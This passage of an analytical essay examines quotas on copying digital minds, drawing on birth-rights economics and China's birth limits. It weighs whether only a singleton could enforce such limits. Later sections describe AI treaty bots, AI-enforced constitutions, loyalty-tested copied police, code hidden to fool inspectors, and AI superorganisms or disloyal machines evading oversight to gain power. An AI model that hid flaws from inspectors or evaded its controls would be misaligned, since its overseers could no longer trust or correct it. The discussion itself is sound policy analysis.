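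The authority might also let the ceiling rise as the economy grows. If it rises by a fraction g each year, the rule becomes Q ≤ (d + g)N. With a death risk of 1 in a million and a ceiling that rises 1% a year, growth provides 100 million places and deaths provide 10,000. So if minds live very long, almost all places for new minds would come from decisions to raise the ceiling.

Like a limit on the number of minds running at once, the replacement rule doesn't stop an employer from deleting a copy every hour and starting another. It may also give people new reasons to delete minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and replace them with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. Without a ceiling, an owner could buy more hardware and keep both, but under the replacement rule the newer mind can start only if some other mind ends. The authority could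 remove most of this incentive by putting every vacated place into a common pool, so that an owner who deletes a mind has no better claim to its place than anyone else.

Violence could also open places under a quota. Bostrom and Shulman warn that many digital minds may share the same software flaw, so one attack could kill a large number of them and leave their hardware intact for the attacker. If a billion minds died this way, a rule that automatically allowed a new mind for each death would open a billion places, and the attacker's own copies might fill them. The authority would therefore need to keep those places closed until it had restored the victims who had backups.

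### Who gets the places

Suppose the authority has 10 million places a year to give out among 10 billion minds. If it shared them equally, each mind would get a thousandth of a place a year. A mind that wanted a copy would have to save its shares for a thousand years, pool them with others or buy more. Equal shares favour whichever lineage has the most members when the rule begins. If a firm made a billion copies of one mind the day before that, the population would be 11 billion and the firm's lineage would receive one eleventh of all later places. Announcing a quota would therefore start a rush to copy, unless the authority based the shares on a count taken before the announcement. Minds that do not want to copy gain nothing from their shares unless they can sell them.

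A lottery gives out whole places, at odds of 1 in 1,000 if everybody enters. The odds improve if only those who want a copy apply. A lottery suits a poor mind who wants a single copy, because tickets are free and the mind doesn't have to wait a thousand years or find a lender. But copies can apply too, so a lineage with a million members has a million tickets, and it gains as much from rushing to make copies before the quota starts as it would under equal shares.

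An auction gives the places to whoever will pay most, and the money goes to the authority. Who gains then depends on how the authority spends it. If it funded a basic income, for example, minds that never copy themselves would receive some of the money paid by those that do.

If each mind could leave its place to an heir, nobody would have to choose among applicants. Existing lineages would permanently keep their present size, and a newly designed AI could start only if someone left or gave it a place. Inheritance would also remove the benefit of the common pool, because an heir would gain when a mind died, and an owner who named himself as heir could gain by deleting the mind he owned.

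Sharing by lineage gives every lineage the same number of places for new minds, however many members it has. This applies the "citizen units" of the *Superintelligence 18* discussion to births. Members of small lineages gain, while each member of a large one receives almost nothing. Lineages have no reason to multiply before the rule starts, but there is a strong reason to found new ones. A developer could build a thousand slightly different minds from scratch and claim that each was the first of its line. The authority would then have to decide how different two minds must be to count as unrelated, which is as hard as deciding how much editing makes a copy a new person.

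If places are shared out by state, the formula determines which states gain. Shares in proportion to human population would favour populous countries, including poor ones that could sell places to countries with more computers. Shares in proportion to existing digital minds would favour countries that already had data centres, and would start the same rush to copy, this time between governments. A state's share would also control only where a mind starts, since a digital mind can move abroad as a file. *Procreation, migration and tradable quotas*, by Gosseries and de la Croix, considers birth quotas and migration together for humans, and one of its schemes is a market in emigration permits for skilled people. States with digital citizens would probably need some rule on migration too, or minds would start wherever places were cheapest and then leave.

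Biological parents would need separate treatment under all six methods, because a single quota would make a couple who want a baby compete with a firm that wants to create ten thousand digital accountants. Bostrom and Shulman think the ease of copying may justify different reproductive rules for digital minds than for otherwise equivalent biological minds.

### Tradable birth rights

Economists have studied the sale of birth rights for human parents. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), Kenneth Boulding proposed giving each woman a certificate for about 2.2 children, roughly enough to keep the population constant. She could sell it in units of a tenth of a child, and a woman with ten units could legally have one child. Boulding expected the rich to buy and the poor to sell, which he thought would also reduce inequality.

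de la Croix and Gosseries (2009), in *Population Policy Through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*, describe this as one of the first proposals for tradable rights of any kind. They extend it in two directions, to a worldwide market and to countries with too few births. In the second case the government would issue exemptions instead of allowances, and people who had fewer children than the target would have to buy exemptions from people who had more.

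Their main result corrects Boulding. Trade in allowances benefits the poor only if allowances are expensive enough, and cheap allowances benefit the rich. In many countries, poor couples have more children than rich ones. If allowances are cheap, poor couples go on having more children and have to buy the allowances that rich couples do not use. If allowances are expensive, the price takes a larger share of a poor couple's income, so poor couples have fewer children and sell allowances. Exemptions benefit the poor because the couples with more children sell them instead of having to buy allowances.

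A small model reproduces the switch. Let Y be what a couple would earn in a lifetime without children, a the number of allowances they receive free, and p the price of one allowance. A child costs them a fraction t of their earnings in lost working time, less a fixed amount of help s from relatives or the state, plus one allowance. If every couple devotes the same fraction k of its total means to children, the number of children n is

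n = k(Y + pa) / (tY − s + p).

Suppose half of all couples would earn 500,000 and the other half 2,000,000. Each child costs a couple a tenth of their earnings, the help is worth 25,000, and couples devote a fifth of their means to children. The price of an allowance then settles where the number of children equals the number of allowances.

| Free allowances per couple | Price of one allowance | Children per poor couple | Children per rich couple | Payment between them |
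|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | 4.0 | 2.3 | none |
| 3 | 2,100 | 3.7 | 2.3 | each poor couple pays 1,600 |
| 2 | 31,250 | 2.0 | 2.0 | none |
| 1.5 | 69,500 | 1.3 | 1.7 | each poor couple receives 15,400 |

The poor switch from buying allowances to selling them when the price p rises above s/(1 − ta), which is 31,250 if each couple receives two allowances.

"Benefit" here means only money. In the last row, poor couples receive 15,400 but have two-thirds fewer children than they would without a limit, while rich couples have only a quarter fewer. Gadoury-Sansfaçon (2025) objects in *A Critique of Negotiable Reproductive Rights as a Population Control Measure* that such markets would reinforce economic and social injustice and introduce a eugenic element. The model partly supports the first objection even where the money flows to the poor, since they are paid to give up something that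 the rich mostly keep. De la Croix and Gosseries also find that a policy that encourages births lowers the next generation's average level of education.

### When the buyer profits from each copy

Parents pay for children out of their own income, and they stop after a few because each child takes up their time. A firm that buys a place under the quota for a copy has neither limit, because the copy can earn back its costs and the thousandth copy takes no more of the owner's time than the first.

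The earlier lawyer example shows what a place under a quota might be worth. A copy cost 15,000 a year, with 10,000 going to living expenses and 5,000 to interest on its hardware. If a quota keeps the wage at 100,000, another copy earns 85,000 a year more than it costs, and at 10% interest a lender would pay up to 850,000 for the place.

The quota has then protected the wages of the lawyers who already exist, but the new copy is no better off than it would have been without a quota. It starts with a debt of 900,000 for its place and its hardware, pays 90,000 a year in interest and keeps 10,000. An original willing to live on 1,000 a year as a copy could bid 940,000, so an auction would favour the minds willing to live on least, and this would affect how the population evolves. The authority could prevent this by requiring that every copy keep a decent income after its debts. If a copy had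 to keep 40,000, nobody could profitably bid more than 550,000, and being willing to live on less than that income would no longer help a mind win a place.

The buyer's wealth also matters much less than in de la Croix and Gosseries's market. A penniless lawyer with good prospects can borrow the price of a place and outbid a comfortable couple who want a digital child for its own sake and expect no income from it. The gains from a high price go to people who receive places and do not use them, whether rich or poor. If every mind received an equal tradable share, that share would bring in 850 a year at a death risk of 1 in 1,000, and 85 cents at a risk of 1 in a million. The larger sum would be some compensation for humans who own nothing else, but too little to live on.

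A large copy family might also buy places and leave them empty to limit competition. Without a quota, outsiders would undercut a family that restricted its own numbers, but under a quota the family can keep them out by buying the places they would need. Suppose a family has 1,000 lawyers, and one more rival would lower each lawyer's pay by 100 a year. Keeping the rival out is then worth 100,000 a year to the family. If the place is worth only 85,000 a year to the rival, the family will win the auction.

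Making unused places lapse would help a little, although the family could fill them with minds trained for some other trade. A limit on how many places one lineage may hold would work better, but the authority would have to define a lineage. Bostrom and Shulman expect that better coordination technology could help companies form cartels and resist the regulation meant to control them, so the authority could not count on such families to break up on their own.

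### Sharing a vote among copies

People can have reason to copy a mind for the votes the copies would bring as well as for their work. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal that copies share their creator's vote would remove the voting incentive, since an original and nine copies would have a tenth of a vote each. The rule would also need little enforcement, because hidden copies couldn't vote and declaring them would add no votes.

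How the vote is divided matters once copies make copies. Suppose an original makes B, so that each has half a vote, and B later makes C. If all three share equally, the original loses a sixth of a vote because of B's decision. If B has to split its own half, the original keeps half a vote, and B and C have a quarter each. Under the second rule, only the mind that decided to copy loses voting power, but the latest copies get very little. After ten successive splits, the newest copy would have less than a thousandth of a vote.

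Vote-sharing does not change the economic reasons for copying. An extra copy of a lawyer is as profitable as before, and if each copy is entitled to a basic income, a lineage still collects more as it grows, unless its members have to share that too. Some political incentive also remains, since copies with a tiny fraction of a vote can still canvass, donate and write propaganda. A million copies who volunteer tirelessly for a party might win it more votes than they would have added by casting a full vote each.

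The rule also works only if the creator has a vote. A company has no vote to share, so the minds it builds from scratch would either have no votes or need votes of their own. If each new design received one vote, a company that wanted 51 million loyal voters would build 51 million slightly different minds instead of copying one.

Vote-sharing could also leave most of the population with hardly any say. If a million emulated people each made 9,999 copies, their lineages would have 10 billion members and a million votes. In a society with 100 million humans who had one vote each, these lineages would make up 99% of the population and cast 1% of the votes. This may be fair while the copies are nearly identical, because they would all vote the same way, but it becomes harder to defend after they have lived different lives for fifty years. Shulman and Bostrom point out, however, that if each copy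 had a full vote, democratic principles would give such a majority control over taxes, transfer payments and property.

Bostrom and Shulman also consider limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass-replication, so that nobody gains by making them. They hold that two minds who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status, but they defend treating these copies unequally in law for practical reasons. The copies would still have less political power because of an offence their maker committed.

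### China's birth limits

No state has tried quotas on digital minds, but China limited human births for half a century. The best-known part, the one-child limit, lasted from about 1980 to 2015, and Wikipedia's *One-child policy* dates the whole programme from 1970 to 2021. The programme is by far the largest test of quotas on record, though it is hard to interpret.

The programme began with targets for population growth. In 1971 the government approved a plan to cut growth from 2.5% a year to 1% in the cities and 1.5% in the countryside by 1975. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes how officials turned such targets into rules under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". City women had to wait until 25 to marry and rural women until 23. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and could have at most two children in the city or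 three in the countryside. Some factories had quotas for births as well as for production. A woman there without a birth allotment was not supposed to become pregnant, even if she had fewer than two children.

Birth planning workers in each village, neighbourhood and urban workplace recorded women's contraceptive use, and often their menstrual cycles, to catch unauthorised pregnancies early. They pressed women to have abortions, and pressed rural women who had a third child to accept sterilisation or an intrauterine device (IUD). Official statistics show that the pressure rose well before the one-child limit. Doctors inserted 6.17 million IUDs in 1971 and 13.95 million in 1973. Female sterilisations more than doubled, from 2.51 million in 1978 to 5.29 million in 1979.

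The one-child limit that followed had many exceptions. Couples in which both partners were only children could always have two. From the mid-1980s, most rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, which produced an average allowance of about 1.5 children. The government enforced the limit with fines. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) reports that violators typically paid two to seven years' income, compared with two to seven months' income under Vietnam's milder two-child policy. From 2013, China let couples have two children if either partner was an only child. In October 2015 it announced that all couples could have two, a change that Whyte (2015) called "too little, too late" in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*.

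Many families hid children instead of paying. Local officials had reason to help them, because higher authorities judged the officials by birth figures. Goodkind regards Chinese fertility reports as unreliable for this reason. Since the 1970s, officials had threatened to deny babies born outside the quota household registration, which gave access to ration coupons, schooling and other benefits. China's 2010 census found about 13 million people without registration, though not all of them were children born outside the quota.

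The limits also changed which children parents had. Many Chinese parents wanted at least one son, and a couple allowed only one or two births had fewer chances of having one. As ultrasound spread, more couples aborted female fetuses. In the 2010 census, the ratio at birth was about 118 boys to 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. Quotas were not the only cause, since South Korea had a skewed ratio in the 1990s without birth quotas. Li, Yi and Zhang (2011) tried to isolate the policy's effect by comparing the Han majority with ethnic minorities, who were mostly exempt from the one-child limit, and attributed most of the rise during the 1980s to the policy.

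Demographers agree much less about how many births the limits prevented. The government claimed 400 million. An official study behind such claims assumed that China would still have had about 28 births per 1,000 people in 1998 without the programme. The actual figure was below 16. Whyte, Wang and Cai call the 400 million a myth. They argue that up to three quarters of the fall in fertility since 1970 happened before the one-child limit began, and that economic development explains most of the rest. In their view, tightening the limit from two or three children to one added much misery and prevented relatively few births. They don't conclude that coercion had no effect, since they describe the 1970s campaign as highly coercive too.

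Goodkind answers with a comparison his critics had proposed. Wang, Cai and a colleague had listed 16 countries whose birth rates in 1970 resembled China's. Goodkind calculated that if China's fertility had followed their average, its population in 2015 would have been 520 million larger, and he attributes about 400 million of this to the one-child era. Using Vietnam as the comparison gives a total of 360 million, and using India gives 940 million. The figures include the descendants of people who were never born, and from about 2012 those descendants account for most of the missing births each year.

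Goodkind also explains why fertility fell so little in the 1980s. China's government lowered the minimum age of marriage in 1980, which brought many first births forward. At the same time it broke up the collective farms, which weakened local monitoring and gave rural parents more reason to want children. He thinks fertility would have risen without the one-child limit. His best evidence is that China reached 1.5 births per woman in 2000 with an income per head of about $2,900, while Taiwan reached the same level in 2001 with more than $27,000.

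The income comparison makes it hard to believe that development alone brought Chinese fertility so low so early. The totals are much less secure, because they attribute the whole gap between China and the other countries to policy, and they vary by a factor of more than two depending on the country chosen. Vietnam had a two-child limit from the late 1980s, so the figure of 360 million partly compares a harsh quota with a mild one. Local experiments do not settle the matter either. Couples in Yicheng County were allowed two children and fertility there was still low, but the county's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s, and its officials were highly coercive. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) later extended the argument to the policy's politics and legacies.

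Births did not recover when the limits ended. The United Nations estimated Chinese fertility at about one child per woman in 2024. This fits the view that most couples no longer wanted larger families, but it also fits Goodkind's suggestion that decades of birth planning had changed how many children they wanted.

### Which lessons apply to software

What happened with hidden children would probably happen with minds too. A state that reports on its own compliance with a quota would have the same reason to overlook extra minds as a Chinese county official had to overlook extra children. Denying legal status to unlicensed copies, as was done to unregistered children, could be more dangerous for the copies than it was for the children, since a firm could keep such a copy at work with little fear that it would go to court.

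Fines would probably deter firms less than they deterred parents. At a wage of 100,000, the harshest Chinese penalty, seven years' income, would be 700,000. An extra lawyer is worth 850,000 to its owner, so even a firm that expected to be caught every time would make the copy and pay the fine, as long as the copy could keep working. To deter firms, the authority would have to set the fine above that value or confiscate the copy's future earnings.

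China's skewed sex ratio suggests that people become choosier about which children they have when they can have only a few. Chinese parents could choose little besides a child's sex, and only by abortion, whereas a developer can choose almost everything about a digital mind and test many versions before using a place in the quota. A quota on digital minds would therefore affect the make-up of the population at least as much as its size, and the authority would need to decide whether that was acceptable.

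Falling demand for new copies, however, would do little to limit their number. The critics argue that development caused much of the fall in China's birth rate because most couples came to want small families. Among digital minds, a few willing copiers could fill every vacancy the rest left, and higher wages would make each copy more profitable.

Lapses in enforcement also had a limited effect in China because humans reproduce slowly. Enforcement was lax for much of the 1980s, and the population still grew by only about 17% in the decade. A digital population that doubled every week would be about a thousand times larger after ten weeks without enforcement, if there were enough hardware to run it.

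## Who could enforce a worldwide limit

China could limit births without needing its neighbours to do the same, because a baby born elsewhere took about two decades to become a worker or a soldier. A state that limited digital minds might fall behind within months if its neighbours went on copying, and minds that wanted more copies could move to those countries as files. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could control how such a population evolves.

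### What counts as a singleton

According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton's highest decision-making agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

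A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, even if the machine only guaranteed security in the background and people hardly noticed it. Bostrom's 2004 paper adds a stable alliance of leading powers. The least familiar kind has no government and relies on a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can tell who obeys it, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and it may spread to everyone.

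Such a code for copying might require firms to trade only with firms that start minds under licence. This would work only while outsiders needed the trade. Suppose a country that allows unrestricted copying loses all its trade with the other countries, which had provided a fifth of its income. If its economy doubles every two weeks, it makes up the loss in four or five days. A boycott would be more effective if the other countries made the chips that the outsider needed, because losing the chips would slow its growth.

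Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad enough that he would count a permanent alliance of the leading states, if it could impose the limit on everyone. So even if only a singleton could enforce a lasting limit, nobody would have to set up a world government first.

### Why one state's limit might not last

Bostrom's argument is about more than numbers. He fears that competition could eliminate "eudaemonic" agents, by which he means minds that are conscious and still do some things for their own sake, such as joking, playing and making music. He wants society to change which minds reproduce most, for example by taxing some kinds and subsidising others. A limit on copying would be another way of doing this, and the argument then has five steps:

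1. Among minds that can copy themselves freely, those that put the most into copying come to dominate.
2. A state can prevent this inside its own borders by limiting copying.
3. The limit makes the state less productive, unless it happens to be the policy that maximises output.
4. States without the limit therefore grow faster, and in the long run the state that has it loses its influence, disappears or gives the limit up.
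5. A singleton has no outside competitors, so only a singleton can keep the limit for good.

Selection, the process by which types that leave more copies become more common, would thus return among states after a government had stopped it among minds. Bostrom adds that a government may abandon its policy early if it expects to lose this competition, so the effects could appear long before any state falls behind.

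Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the spread of farming as a historical parallel. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farmers tended to win fights over territory, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although most people would probably not have chosen this. He also argues that countries sometimes keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects such practices survive because modern societies are rich and technology changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to spread everywhere.

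Assadi also mentions that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. These rules, which no world government imposed, may be the closest precedent for a worldwide limit on copying. But a country gains little by cloning people, since a clone takes as long to grow up as any other child. The precedent would be much stronger if cloning quickly produced skilled adults and countries still restricted it.

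Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, disagree about whether to have a limit but agree that it would have to be worldwide. Hanson says that keeping wages up would take population controls "far more Draconian than those in China", and that somebody would have to prevent "free wage zones". The bioethicist James Hughes, who favours controls, agrees that this requires global governance.

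### What a limit costs in growth

The third step of the argument, that a limit makes a state less productive, depends on the kind of limit. Suppose each mind produces 15 units a year, one unit keeps it running, and the hardware for another mind costs 14. If minds receive only that one unit and the hardware's owners reinvest the rest, the economy grows by 100% a year. If the state guarantees every mind 10 units, only 5 remain for new hardware, and growth falls to 36%. A headcount cap stops growth through new minds, though the state could still buy faster hardware for the minds it has. A birth bond might slow growth less than either, because the creator has to save the money and the fund can invest it in the same economy.

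Some restrictions could raise growth. Developers will not pay for expensive training if anybody can copy the trained mind, so a state that protected developers by licensing copying might outgrow one that did not. Bostrom's argument allows for this, since it exempts policies that maximise output. But competition would then keep the limit at whatever level was best for growth, and the minds might still be poor.

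A state could also use mindless software. If such software could do all the work, a cap on minds would not slow growth. Bostrom thinks non-sentient robots that owned property could in theory leave eudaemonic agents with more resources, because there would be more in total. The cap would then keep new minds from having poor lives, but it would not protect anyone's wages.

### How soon a slower state falls behind

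Suppose a state with a limit begins with an economy S times as large as that of a state without one. If the limited economy doubles every L weeks and the unlimited one every U weeks, the unlimited one catches up after

log₂(S) / (1/U − 1/L) weeks.

The table shows how long this takes if the limited state starts out nine times as large, with 90% of their combined output.

| Growth without a limit | Growth with a limit | Time until the economies are equal |
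|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2% a year | 225 years |
| doubles every year | doubles every two years | 6.3 years |
| doubles every 4 weeks | doubles every 4.4 weeks | 2.7 years |
| doubles every 2 weeks | doubles every 4 weeks | 13 weeks |

Caplan's doubts about very fast growth therefore matter more here than they did for the wage argument. At today's growth rates, a leading state could keep an expensive limit for two centuries and repeal it later. If economies doubled every few weeks, a state could lose its lead within three years even if the limit slowed its growth only slightly.

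Shulman expects the advantage to go to states that allow what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. An employer who runs a fresh copy for each job and then deletes it depends on such workers. Shulman takes seriously the possibility that the economy could double in weeks, and argues that one nation that allowed superorganisms could then soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other nations might abandon their own rules to prevent this. If they did not, the less regulated nation might spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary.

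### Leads, defences and deterrents

A leading state could stop the others from copying minds freely. Shulman thinks that a large enough economic or technological lead might let one power disarm its rivals. But that power would then be a singleton or something close to it, so the example supports Bostrom's conclusion.

Strong defences offer an alternative. Assadi points out that if no state can conquer another, each can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. His example is the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering because, for most of history, farmers could not reach such remote islands. He adds that distance could eventually give the same protection, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. A society might compete as hard as it could until its defences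 were secure, and only then introduce the limit it wanted.

Defence may be enough for a state that wants a comfortable life for its own citizens, even if its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. But defence fails if the limit is meant to prevent trillions of poor minds from coming into existence, because they will be created elsewhere. Bostrom would regard even secure survival as a disaster, because the fastest-growing powers would take all the resources that nobody yet owned.

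Most of those resources are in space. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a society with access to them could quickly become far larger than societies without it. A defence that protects a state against an equal may not protect it against a rival with a thousand times its resources. Bostrom and Shulman suspect that rivals would race to outgrow each other rather than attack at once, because the winner could then easily coerce the others. They therefore suggest supplementing the Outer Space Treaty and similar agreements.

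Nuclear weapons can make up for some difference in size. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but Assadi notes that its weapons give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. This protection would end if rivals learned to block the missiles. It also depends on the rivals' citizens being afraid to die. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its enemy in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. This would be terrible for ordinary people, but a superorganism would experience it much like the routine deletion of workers, because it could rebuild on newly made hardware, using what it had captured. If its population doubled every week, it would recover its numbers in a little over three weeks.

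Other threats might still work against such a power. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties for self-sacrificing groups at the group's goals or at the people who created it. A slower state might therefore threaten the factories and stored files its rival would need in order to recover, or the project the rival's members were willing to die for. It would have to find out where these were and what the rival valued, and both would be harder than locating a city.

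### Limits by treaty

States might also limit copying by agreement. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s without government help. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered places, far enough apart not to interfere with each other. Each fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved to the next one each day, and they monitored the arrangement themselves. As an example of cooperation between states, Assadi cites the successful international campaign against CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer.

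Cheating was less of a threat to the fishing and CFC agreements than it would be to a limit on copying minds. A fisher could see a rival fishing in the wrong place, and a country that kept making CFCs did not become powerful by doing so. A state that broke a copying agreement might be too strong to punish by the time other states found out.

Assadi calls this a commitment problem. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 without fighting. The stronger country is now even stronger, and nothing prevents it from demanding more. Lack of information is a separate obstacle, because a state may be unable to prove its strength without revealing how to attack it. Assadi thinks cryptography or reliable lie detectors might one day help with this, but warns that technology could also make deception easier.

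He also reports a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for environmental treaties, under which each country would deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if it broke the rules. For copying, the deposit would have to be much larger, and it would have to grow. If a state deposited a tenth of its annual output and its economy then doubled every month, the deposit would be worth about 0.002% of annual output after a year, and losing it would deter nobody. Whoever holds the money must also be able to keep it from the strongest member, which again requires an authority that no single state can overpower.

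### Police and inspectors made from saved states

Any authority that limits copying needs enforcers it can rely on, and Shulman suggests making them from a single emulation. The authority would test copies of the candidate exhaustively, put them in staged situations and examine the software directly to check their loyalties. It would then save a state that had passed and run as many copies as it needed. A fresh copy from the same saved state would replace each officer after a short period of work, before experience could change the officer's values. Shulman thinks there might be one such copy for every other resident.

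At that ratio, half the population would be police, which means 5 billion officers under a ceiling of 10 billion minds. If each officer served for a day and was then replaced, the authority would start about 1.8 trillion minds a year, while the quota it enforced might allow everyone else 10 million. Even a force a thousandth of that size would require 1.8 billion new minds a year. The authority would need an exemption from its own licensing rule, and it would have to delete or store the retired officers. Shulman answers that members of a superorganism could consent to deletion. But the authority would have chosen the officers partly for their willingness to consent, and he and Bostrom later warned against relying on such consent.

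Because rival states would not trust one another's police, Shulman proposes enforcing treaties with joint teams that include copies from each party's lineage. A team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. Its members would all inspect the same sensor feeds, and each could independently alert the outside world. Regular resets and restricted messages would protect the host country's secrets. Such teams could let many superorganisms enforce agreements with each other, and Shulman thinks that on a large enough scale the result would be a singleton.

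To hide a violation from such a team, a state would have to deceive or corrupt every other member's copies. However, a single dishonest member could raise a false alarm, and outsiders might be unable to check it without seeing the secrets the arrangement was meant to protect. Even after a true alarm, governments would still have to agree to act.

### Treaty bots and AI-enforced constitutions

Bostrom and Shulman propose treaty bots, AI systems that two or more parties build to carry out and enforce an agreement. For many purposes, these bots would have to be at least as intelligent as humans. A treaty bot for a copying quota might, for example, control the machines that make AI chips and refuse to supply chips to a state that had exceeded its share.

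Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways rivals might come to trust a bot. They could build it together, so that both understood how it worked, but this fails if either side cannot detect flaws the other has hidden. Or the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, which makes a hidden trick less likely but fails if the less skilled side cannot design a capable enough bot. Both methods may fail if one side is far ahead of the other, which could soon happen in an economy that doubles every few weeks.

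Assadi gives an example of how hard hidden flaws can be to find. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers try to write malicious code that looks harmless to expert judges. The 2015 task was to write a program for nuclear disarmament inspections. Inspectors would measure an object, and the program would report only whether it resembled a real warhead, to keep the warhead's design secret. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept. The trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows formal proofs of what a program does. Even with such proofs, Assadi notes, the parties could misinterpret a program they had written together.

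Bots built like today's AI systems would be even harder to check. Assadi thinks advanced systems of that kind might find their own code almost as hard to understand or change as people find their brains. Bostrom and Shulman write that AI seems more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, draws on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman to describe how AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely. It assumes a global hegemon, which could be a dominant country, company, coalition or world government. The hegemon would build an AGI that understood the constitution and aimed to enforce it. The AGI would then either run the country or settle disputes among police and military robots designed to obey the constitution. The hegemon would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody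 could destroy them all. It would also reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

A population ceiling could be one article of such a constitution, with a rule for raising it as the economy grew. But the design requires giving an AGI exactly the intended goal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. It also assumes that a hegemon already exists, so it explains how a singleton could last but not how one would form. Forethought's essay does consider a world without a hegemon, in which a single country could lock in its own constitution. This would last if the country later became the hegemon or kept a stable share of world power. Bostrom's argument implies that a country with a costly limit on copying would have trouble doing either.

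MacAskill thinks two countries could also make a permanent treaty if they verified that every police and military AI on both sides was loyal to it. They would do this by reading the systems' goals from their internal workings, which he says future methods would make possible "in principle at least". The treaty would then no longer depend on either government's good faith. But the verification would have to be nearly perfect, because a small force of disloyal machines might be able to protect a secret copying programme while it grew.

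### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson answered Shulman's paper in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that minds who share values can coordinate somewhat better, but he doubts that large groups can share values without great effort. Close loyalty has arisen mainly in small units, both in evolution and in human organisations. The parts of one brain share more than the members of a species do, and a team shares more than a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may also drift apart, and detecting and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

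Hanson also thinks that running many short-lived copies of one mind would slow innovation. Copies that specialise learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. The copy with the best average performance across all tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from superorganisms. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its running costs. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations might be somewhat larger than they are now, and has given no reason to expect one that covers the world.

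If Hanson is right, superorganisms give a state less of an advantage. A state with a limit then has more time but would still fall behind, because a state with contracts and free copying can grow very fast without superorganisms, as Hanson predicts. His reply therefore weakens Shulman's account of how a singleton might arise more than it weakens Bostrom's reasons for wanting one.

The objection about innovation also matters less for police than for most workers, because an officer who checks licences does not have to be the best at anything. But an officer who forgets each day's work cannot learn from it, so the authority would have to update the saved state whenever somebody invented a new way of cheating, and then test the officer's loyalty again.

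### The risk of permanent tyranny

Shulman acknowledges that police copied from a single saved mind could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Until now, dictators have been mortal and have relied on other people to carry out their orders. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that better coordination technology could make despots harder to overthrow, and so less willing to consider what anybody else wants.

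A world authority would also have no other states to check it. Bostrom points out that if a single state adopts ruinous policies, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of this would help under a bad singleton. Caplan makes a similar argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), which Assadi quotes. He argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable, because a ruler who avoids all change does not have to work out which changes are dangerous. Bostrom conceded in 2004 that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime, but he said that whether anyone should promote one now was a separate question.

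His reply to the general worry is that a singleton could be minimal. It could leave most decisions to local governments and keep a variety of societies so that each could learn from the others. A minimal singleton is less plausible for limiting copies than for some other tasks. An authority that only prevented nuclear war might not need to know much about private life, but one that enforced a population ceiling would have to monitor any computer that could run a mind, and most of the people it governed would live in those computers.

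Whoever enforced the limit would also decide which minds could be created. MacAskill expects that a future dictatorship might not need to spy on its citizens, because it could design them to approve of it. A licensing office could have the same effect more gradually by approving loyal applicants and refusing the rest. A lottery for places would give officials less opportunity to do this than judging each applicant would.

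Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise AI security forces, with active measures to prevent coups. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes says that a powerful AI that was legitimate but not accountable would be a "benevolent monarchy". He wants a body that people can control and replace. But accountability is hard to combine with a permanent limit, because a majority that wants more copies may vote to repeal it. A limit that nobody can repeal, however, can't be corrected if it turns out to be far too low.

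### Will a world authority form?

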